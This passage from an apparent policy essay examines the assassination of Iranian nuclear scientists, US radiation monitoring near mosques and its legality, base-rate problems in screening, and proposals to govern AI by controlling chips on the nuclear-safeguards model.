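Podvig asked where a campaign like this stops, and whether Israel would go on to kill physics students. Kia's death nine months later suggests that the range of targets had already widened, although little is known about his work. If less senior scientists can replace the leaders, as Fitzpatrick believes, an attacker who wants a lasting effect has to kill the replacements too, and each further group is larger and less involved.

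Attacks on universities affect many more people than the named targets. In 2026, physicists including John Ellis of King's College London signed an open letter calling on all sides to stop attacking civilian scientific and educational sites, Physics World reported. According to another Physics World article, Alimohammadi had represented Iran at SESAME, the only scientific project in the Middle East on which Iran and Israel cooperate. The archive also places him among the leaders of Amad, so he seems to have been both a bomb designer and one of the few Iranian physicists in regular contact with Israelis.

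### What the killings cost the inspectors

To understand a nuclear programme, the IAEA needs to know who does what in it and, where possible, to talk to those people. Tobey warned that killing scientists would give Iran a reason, or at least an excuse, to withhold their names and deny access to them. Iran was already doing so when he wrote. The Associated Press report of December 2011 that named Hashemitabar also said Iran would not let the IAEA question him.

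Secrecy also makes intelligence harder to collect. A scientist who believes that a careless remark could get him killed will talk less to colleagues, let alone to foreigners. Israel and the United States have tried to exploit this fear by offering safety or money to informants. The United States announced its reward more than a year after the June strikes, which suggests that the two governments still lacked important information. Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program despite Trump’s claims* (2026) implies as much by contrasting the offer with the president's claim to have obliterated the programme.

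Diplomacy suffered as well. After Fakhrizadeh's death, George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment hoped that Iran would not react as the assassins wanted and would work with the incoming American president to revive the 2015 deal, but he thought this would take a lot of luck. In June 2025 Israel attacked shortly before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet for a sixth round of talks, and in February 2026 war again began during negotiations.

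The clearest harm came with the law that Iran brought into force on 1 July 2025, which suspended cooperation with the IAEA until Iran received assurances about the security of its nuclear facilities and scientists. The inspectors cannot give such assurances because they have no control over Israeli air strikes. Iran is still bound by its safeguards agreement, and it would probably have imposed some restrictions after the bombing of its facilities even if every scientist had survived. But the killings gave Iran a grievance that other governments could understand, and Iran used it to keep inspectors away from the uranium.

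## Watching a small profession compared with watching the public

To stop the spread of nuclear weapons, governments mostly watched people who handled fissile material, sold equipment or knew how to build a bomb. The clearest exception came in the United States after September 2001, when federal agencies began checking ordinary travellers for radioactive material and secretly looking for it around homes and mosques.

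### Detectors at the border

In October 2002 the United States began installing radiation detectors at its ports and border crossings. The largest are portal monitors, fixed detectors that cars, trucks and containers pass through. GAO reported that the government had 670 of them by December 2005 and, in *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016), almost 1,400. PBS (2006) reported official figures showing that 80% of private vehicles were screened on the northern border and 74% on the southern one. In the 2011 budget year, officers screened about 24.3 million containers, according to the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (2013).

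A portal monitor comes close to watching material alone. It measures radiation from every vehicle in the lane in the same way, and nobody needs to know who is driving. Ceramics, fertiliser and granite tiles are naturally radioactive enough to set it off, and an officer must then scan the vehicle again before it can leave. A driver who has recently had a radioactive medical treatment can also set off a detector, and the officer then has to ask about the driver's health as well as the cargo.

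Such alarms are common. According to CBRNE Central, a trade news site, improvements to the monitors cut alarms by more than 230,000 a year and saved over 57,000 hours of work, or about 15 minutes per alarm. HSToday, another trade publication, reports that replacement monitors gave more false alarms in tests than the government had planned for.

### The searches near mosques

A magazine article, Kaplan's *Nuclear Monitoring of Muslims Done Without Search Warrants* (2005), revealed a very different programme. Since early 2002 the FBI and the Energy Department's Nuclear Emergency Support Team had secretly measured radiation at more than a hundred Muslim sites around Washington, including mosques, homes, businesses and warehouses, and had done the same in at least five other cities when the threat level rose. One reason for the monitoring was al-Qaeda's interest in nuclear technology, which evidence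 from camps in Afghanistan had confirmed. Officials also feared a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Guarding plutonium and HEU would not prevent one, because it can be made with radioactive sources from hospitals and industry instead of fissile material.

At the programme's peak, three vehicles checked 120 sites a day from an FBI list. The teams worked daily for about ten months, so they may have made up to 36,000 checks in Washington alone. One of Kaplan's sources said there were many false positives, one or two of them alarming, but the teams never found a bomb. The same source said colleagues who questioned the programme "nearly lost their jobs".

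The detectors worked on much the same principle as those at the border, but here the FBI chose the targets, and according to the participants nearly all of them were Muslim. The programme was therefore a case of watching people, even though the detectors measured only radiation. The people concerned were not told. *Monitoring of Muslims Addressed by FBI*, a press report on the website of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, states that after the disclosure two Muslim organisations filed freedom of information requests to learn which sites the FBI had monitored.

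Officials confirmed the monitoring but denied choosing sites because of religion. They told Kaplan that their investigations were "intelligence driven and based on a criminal predicate". A Justice Department spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the government had also used such measures at every major national event (*FBI Monitors for Radiation at Some Mosques*). Nobody outside the government can test the denial without seeing the list of sites. It may be literally true if tips about al-Qaeda kept leading agents to Muslim sites, but agents found nothing at more than a hundred places, which suggests that many of the tips were weak.

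### Whether the searches needed a warrant

The FBI requested no warrants and maintained that it needed none because its teams took their radiation readings from publicly accessible areas, as JURIST's *FBI confirms radiation monitoring of Muslim mosques, businesses, homes* (2005) reports. In up to 15% of cases, the teams had to enter private property, such as a driveway or a mosque car park, to get an accurate reading. "If a delivery man can access it, so can we," one official said. Another official argued that the tests were too frequent for agents to go to court each time.

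The main obstacle to this position was *Kyllo v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision of June 2001. Federal agents had pointed a heat sensor at a house in Oregon to check whether the owner was growing marijuana under lamps. The court ruled 5–4 that this was a search. According to Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, the rule covers devices "not in general public use" that reveal details of a home that officers could previously have learned only by going inside. Such a search is presumptively unreasonable without a warrant. David Cole, a constitutional lawyer at Georgetown University, thought the same reasoning protected homes and private offices from radiation checks. In his view, agents could stand on the driveway but not use a device there to intrude on privacy.

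Two other law professors, Orin Kerr and Eugene Volokh, were less sure in The Volokh Conspiracy's *FBI Radiation Surveillance Program*, a discussion on a legal blog. Kerr asked whether sampling the radiation around a building differs from measuring the heat of its wall, and whether a rule about homes also covers mosques and warehouses. Volokh took the objection seriously but thought the searches should be lawful, because preventing a dirty bomb is more urgent than solving ordinary crimes. Kerr pointed out that American law already relaxes the warrant requirement for some government purposes other than collecting criminal evidence.

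Another defence is that the detector is like a drug-sniffing dog. The Supreme Court allows dog sniffs partly because they reveal only contraband, according to *The Fourth Amendment* (Levey, 2010), a Sandia National Laboratories paper by a researcher without legal training. The comparison is weak because a radiation reading outside a house might reveal that somebody inside is having cancer treatment. Levey found no Supreme Court ruling on radiation detection as of 2010, so the question was still open eight years after the searches began.

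### The numbers

The groups that governments have watched vary enormously in size. The last column of this table shows how many innocent people a test would flag if it were wrong about 1% of them. The 1% is an illustration, because nobody knows the true error rate of any of these programmes.

| Who was covered | People | Wrongly flagged at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian scientists on Israel's first list, 2025 | About 100 | 1 |
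| Technical staff on Iraq's list for the IAEA | 430 | 4 |
| Energy Department reliability programme, late 2000s | About 10,000 | 100 |
| Defense Department reliability programme, 1980s average | About 99,000 | 990 |
| Residents of Russia's ten closed nuclear cities, late 1990s | About 750,000 | 7,500 |
| Students and researchers entering 14 fields in the Netherlands, since March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
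| The American public | About 300 million | 3 million |

Wrongly flagging one innocent person in 100 is far worse on Israel's list than in a workplace, because a person on that list may be killed. For measures with milder consequences, the size of the group being watched matters a great deal. Suppose that 10 people in a workforce of 10,000 would steal fissile material, and that a test catches 9 of them but also flags one in 100 of the others. Managers then have about 109 people to look into, of whom roughly one in 12 would steal. A security officer who spent a day on each could finish in six months.

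Now suppose 300 people in a population of 300 million are plotting an attack. The same test catches 270 of them but also flags 3 million innocent people, so only about one suspect in 11,000 is a plotter. Investigating each suspect for one day would take more than 13,000 investigators a year. The test is as accurate as before, but plotters are much rarer in the general public than potential thieves are among people with access to the material.

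Mistakes also accumulate when a reliability programme screens the same small workforce every year. If it wrongly flagged 1% of innocent staff each year, and the errors were independent, an innocent employee would have about a 26% chance of being flagged at least once in a 30-year career (1 − 0.99^30). In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those with a chronic illness or debts.

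A false alarm matters less when someone can clear it up quickly. In a 1976 case that Levey describes, the Supreme Court let immigration officers at checkpoints send drivers for a second inspection without any particular reason. They sent about 1% of vehicles, and the inspection averaged three to five minutes. A second scan also clears up a radiation alarm caused by granite tiles. But doubts about someone's loyalty can last for years because no instrument can settle them.

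### Why a profession is easier to monitor fairly

An American weapons technician agrees to drug tests and record checks when she takes the job, and she can avoid both by working elsewhere. The checks are tied to particular duties and end when she leaves them. If the Energy Department revokes her certification, she can ask for a hearing before a judge. A family near Washington whose driveway the FBI used had not consented, could not find out why agents had chosen their house, and had no decision to appeal.

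Checking the technician is also easier to justify than checking the family, because she has access to material that could kill thousands of people. Few members of the public ever come near fissile material, so monitoring them for nuclear theft would be almost entirely wasted. Because the material is scarce, monitoring can be limited to people who have accepted it as part of their work.

This justification has limits even inside a nuclear plant, because consent means less in a town with one employer and the Defense Department's programme gives staff weaker rights of appeal. It is still a good justification for watching employees, but a much weaker one for watching a profession, whose members may have different employers and governments.

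The Iraqi engineers on the IAEA's list had never agreed to let foreign inspectors track them, and the Iranian physicists on Israel's list had not agreed to be targets. The argument that people who work on a secret bomb give up any claim to be left alone may apply to the leaders of such a project. It does not apply to someone who only has the same training, and an outsider often cannot tell the two apart.

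When governments lacked information about individuals, they sometimes used nationality or ethnicity instead. The Dutch courts rejected this in the case of the Iranian students. In the checkpoint case, however, the American Supreme Court saw no constitutional violation even if officers chose drivers largely for "apparent Mexican ancestry", because the inspection was so brief. The difference in stakes helps reconcile the two rulings, since a student could lose a career, while a driver would lose only a few minutes. But small intrusions add up if they always fall on the same group. Nihad Awad of the Council on American-Islamic Relations told the Los Angeles Times that the country was moving towards "a two-tiered system of justice", with fewer rights for Muslims.

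Families are affected too. For every nuclear worker in the closed cities, nearly five other residents lived under the same restrictions. In Iraq, scientists with relatives at home had a reason to keep quiet, and in Iran, Israel's attacks on scientists also killed many of their relatives.

Finally, the profession may not stay small. The Dutch list of sensitive subjects has already grown, partly because ordinary engineering uses the same skills as building centrifuges and missiles. Bostrom sees a similar problem in biology. American laboratories have to vet staff who handle dangerous pathogens, but he notes that the rules still focus on access to samples, while the danger increasingly lies in information and technology. If useful knowledge spreads to every graduate in a subject, a government that wants to watch everyone who has it will have to watch a large part of the educated public.

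### Monitoring everyone

For the extreme case of a weapon that almost anyone could make, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", his deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones that everybody would have to wear around the neck. Software would analyse the pictures and sound as they arrived. If it detected something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station would watch the recording, and could then question the wearer through the device or send the police.

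He calculates that monitoring the entire world would take less than 1% of global economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. The $140 is an assumption about what the technology might one day cost, not its current price. He thinks the system might save money overall by reducing ordinary crime.

False alarms would be a serious problem for such a system. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 300 plotters among 300 million people, that ratio allows 30,000 mistakes, an error rate of 0.01%. A test that was wrong about 1% of innocent people would make mistakes at 100 times that rate. A second check by an officer would help only if officers could reliably recognise a plotter from a recording.

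He also mentions a smaller version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the tag. This would affect far fewer people, but somebody would have to write the list, as the FBI did for its radiation searches.

Bostrom leaves open whether such a weapon will ever be invented and whether the system would do more good than harm overall, and he does not conclude that governments should build it. He warns that constant monitoring could help despots suppress rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people bland and cautious. But he notes that the system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. One answer would be to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring permission from several independent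 bodies before anyone could operate it.

Nielsen thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept such a regime, and suspects that there are alternatives. But he also asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees of privacy and freedom. He is encouraged that most existing surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. For example, an independent body could have reviewed the FBI's list of sites for radiation searches without making it public. But he has not worked out a design, and a guarantee about software would not stop a future government from changing it.

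Another reply is that surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant share of those who would want to destroy civilisation, so a large expansion of policing might create more of them even if the government meant well. The argument is plausible, but his main illustration is a fictional character in Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. This example does not show how large the effect would be.

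Ćirković would rather start by mapping possible technologies to find the dangerous ones before anybody develops them. Governments could then control a few lines of research without monitoring the public. This would be far less intrusive than tagging everyone, but it requires experts to recognise a danger in advance. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine".

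## Proposals to control AI computing hardware on the nuclear model

Some AI researchers fear that companies will build superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people at every mental task, and then lose control of it. Several of them want governments to prevent this by controlling the computer chips it requires. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper, says the primary goal is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". If the comparison holds, governments might be able to limit AI without monitoring the people who build it.

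### Why chips resemble fissile material

A company trains an AI model by running vast amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. The result is a file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Better data and algorithms also improve AI, but they are information, which is harder to control than physical objects such as chips.

Advanced AI chips are also very hard to make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors. Only three firms produce the special memory that AI chips need. China is trying to build its own supply, and experts disagree about how far behind it is.

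Large groups of chips are easy to find. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Chips can also be counted. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares training a model to enriching uranium, because both depend on an input that is hard to produce. It proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and a chip agreement modelled on the NPT. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that these rules alone provide no way to tell where a chip goes after its sale or what its owner does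 with it.

### Buterin's pause switch

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described a simpler control in his January 2025 essay *d/acc*. It would make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He would rather start by making people legally liable for the harm their AI does, and would want this control if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

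Buterin proposes that manufacturers put a small security chip in all new industrial-scale AI hardware. Each week, the chip would need digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, and the hardware would stop if any of the three refused to sign. The signatures would not refer to particular machines, so the bodies could authorise either all of the hardware or none of it. Buterin wants this all-or-nothing rule because he expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from any rule that allows exceptions.

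He proposes the switch partly to avoid broader surveillance. He cites Bostrom's freedom tag as an example of central control, which he distrusts because the people in control may be the danger. His switch would not apply to home computers, and he is willing to let 1 to 10% of computing power escape control so that nobody has to put "spy chips" in laptops or coerce small countries. He also hopes that the nuisance of a weekly signature would make people resist any extension to consumer hardware.

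Buterin's proposal has no interviews, vetting or lists of researchers, so it is close to a chokepoint-only strategy. Its weakness is hidden hardware. Buterin suggests random inspections, but inspectors can only visit sites they know about, and a government that makes its own chips could leave out the security chip. He calls the switch a stopgap because he expects that a task needing a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

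### A draft treaty for the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, wants a much longer halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that the United States and China would lead and that might last for decades. They accept that neither government would sign it today.

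The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would also check that the developer used only permitted methods. Smaller runs would need no permission.

To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory whose chips they could not track would have to stop making them.

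The treaty also bans some research, including work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect that without this ban, training would become so efficient that ordinary home computers would eventually be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would restrict what thousands or tens of thousands of researchers may work on, to avoid having to watch everyone who owns a computer.

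### What the plans require of people

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could interview people who had worked on the banned topics or who worked in related fields, and could track where they were employed. They could also place auditors in companies whose permitted work was hard to distinguish from banned research. Each country would punish violations, and the drafters think the penalties may need to be severe. Informants and their families would be offered asylum.

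A researcher's past or present job would be enough to trigger this monitoring, without any suspicion of wrongdoing. The same was true of the 430 technicians on the list that Iraq gave the IAEA, but Iraq had lost a war and had already hidden a weapons programme. The drafters admit that governments could misuse the tracking of researchers, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a much greater threat to freedom.

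If a country or group kept trying to build superintelligence, treaty members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its hardware. The draft's examples of force all target equipment and facilities, not researchers. In Iran, however, attackers targeted scientists as well as equipment.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight plans for enforcing an AI agreement, including MIRI's. None of the eight relies on hardware controls alone. Five would protect whistleblowers, four would use interviews or human sources, and two would monitor researchers' employment. The remaining three include none of these measures, but each would license developers or check the identity of customers who rent computing power.

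Chip inspectors cannot inspect a data centre they do not know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for national intelligence agencies to look for secret projects, because the IAEA has often learned of violations from such agencies. In the MIRI draft, inspecting a suspicious site requires consensus on a council that would initially consist of the United States and China. That seems to let either country block an inspection of its own sites, which would make informants and spies even more important.

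*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that inspectors interview AI staff in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety. The MIRI draft offers asylum to relatives, which matters because Iraqi scientists had reason to doubt such guarantees while their families remained in Iraq.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher of MIRI (2026), has the fullest list of ways to check on researchers. Of its 28 methods, only five check what declared chips are doing. Eight are for finding or preventing secret projects, and nearly all of those rely on people. They include interviews, sting operations and lie detectors, although Scher acknowledges that scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most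 effective. Szilard proposed a tax-free million for informants, and Scher's model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

For companies that declare their work, Scher suggests installing monitoring software on staff computers and using secure offices where personal phones are not allowed. He warns that governments could use some of his methods for political repression if they adopted them without safeguards.

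He also suggests full-time auditors, like the resident inspectors whom the American nuclear regulator has kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. A company can end this voluntary arrangement, whereas the MIRI draft's auditors would come from the American and Chinese governments and be backed by a treaty. Both kinds of auditor would mainly examine the company's work, but they could hardly follow it without also learning what individual employees do.

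### The falling threshold

Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can keep its threshold, the "significant quantity," at 8 kg for decades. Von Knebel's *Case Study* of IAEA safeguards explains that such thresholds determine how much oversight a country gets, with lighter checks for countries that have very little nuclear material. An AI treaty needs a similar threshold, but the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better methods.

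Scher and colleagues put the fall at threefold a year, citing a 2024 study by Ho and others. This is a historical average, and progress can come in jumps. The same study credits one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving, or nearly two years of average progress. The rate over the life of a treaty could therefore be quite different. Comparing the threefold rate with a sixfold rate, chosen only to illustrate faster progress, shows how much this matters.

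If a limit is exactly right when the treaty begins, after three years it will be too high by a factor of:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 at the threefold rate

6 × 6 × 6 = 216 at the sixfold rate

The MIRI draft shows what this would mean in practice. Someone with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that can stay outside the monitored facilities, would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. As methods improve, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model much sooner:

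| Years after the treaty begins | Training time if the need falls threefold a year | Training time if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 81 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3.4 days |

At the sixfold rate, the run in the last row would also use fewer than 10^22 operations, so it would need no approval.

The drafters deliberately set their limit below the level they consider dangerous, which would give some extra time. If the danger began at 100 times the limit, that margin would last about 4.2 years at the threefold rate and 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. But the actual margin is unknown because nobody knows where the danger begins.

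Governments could keep lowering the limit, which would mean monitoring ever smaller clusters, or they could try to slow the research. Scher's informal guess is that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. If the work fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the limit would be only about 1.4 times too high after three years (3^0.3), instead of 27 times. The chip limit would then last much longer, but mainly because governments were also controlling researchers.

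Chip controls could not enforce the research ban by themselves. Scher cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading AI models came from work that used fewer than eight H100s, and the treaty leaves up to 16 unmonitored. But researchers need larger clusters to check that an idea still works at scale, which gives inspectors another chance to notice banned research.

### Other differences from uranium

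Chips are not radioactive, so no equivalent of the radiation portals used at borders can detect one in a lorry. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists this among the analogy's limits. Inspectors have to look for heat, power use and cooling equipment instead, and these become less distinctive as a site gets smaller. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test and missed every smaller one. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if its owners were hiding it.

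The small sites matter more as the threshold falls. After three years at the threefold rate, about 370 H100s could do what 10,000 do today. At the sixfold rate, 46 would be enough. AI hardware would then pose the same problem for inspectors as centrifuges, which made it possible to enrich uranium in an ordinary-looking building.

Civilian demand is also much greater for AI than for plutonium, which few businesses have any use for. The IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, while one estimate puts the number of data centres large enough to hold 100 H100s at 10,000 to 30,000. Many of these contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to check them. Ansari cites a warning that strict limits on small systems would disrupt a lot of legitimate academic and business work.

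The sharpest difference from plutonium is that people can copy a trained model. Stealing plutonium reduces a plant's stock and yields only as many bombs as the stolen material allows, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The copies can spread indefinitely, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the MIRI draft's limit. Many of these models' weights are public, and the draft has no provision for recalling them. To stop further leaks, companies would have to restrict and monitor staff with access to the weights, much as weapons plants do with staff who have access to plutonium.

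The size of the skilled workforce is less clear. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. A check that flagged 1% of innocent people would flag about 50 company staff, but 100,000 people in a group of ten million. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable figure for those who matter, fewer than the American Defense Department's reliability programme covered in the 1980s. But the people in that programme had accepted monitoring as a condition of a military or government job, and most AI researchers have not.

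This workforce may also become less important. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher expects AI systems to do much of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people, but the systems are very easy to copy, and inspectors cannot watch for job changes as they can with researchers. With research automated, a secret project would need only chips and a capable model. Human sources could still help find the chips, but a project with fewer staff would have fewer people who could report it.

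### What a temporary or partial control could achieve

Chip controls can still be useful despite these differences. Buterin argues that a year in which governments treated AI as a wartime emergency could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He would use the time to strengthen defences against hacking, engineered diseases and manipulation. Secrecy around centrifuges was useful even though it was expected to delay other countries by only two or three years.

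A control can also be valuable even if it misses some of the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million advanced AI chips, or about 5% of the total, might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. That is within the 1 to 10% that Buterin is prepared to let escape, although a million chips held by one determined government would be far more worrying than the same number scattered among small companies. They also conclude that tracking new chips and monitoring known facilities would remain workable as the threshold fell, while efforts to find hidden clusters would fail first.

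Some modest checks could begin soon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests video inspections of data centres, audits of companies that rent out computing power, and checks of whether a customer's stated use for the chips fits its line of business. Officials who license nuclear exports already ask whether a stated use makes sense for the buyer. These checks would help the United States enforce its export rules and would show which methods might work in a later treaty.

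More ambitious hardware may arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. At the threefold yearly rate, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 420 to 6,600 over those five and a half to eight years. Scher and colleagues think that, once the technology exists, governments could add it to existing chips within one or two years if they already knew where the chips were. Buterin's switch would probably be simpler than full monitoring, but Ansari still classes hardware off-switches as needing research and development.

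Very strict controls could also stop working sooner than looser ones. Ansari describes a mathematical model in which severe export restrictions push a rival country to develop its own chip industry earlier. If China could make enough advanced chips at home, the United States and its allies would lose much of their control over supply, and any later limit would depend on China's agreement.
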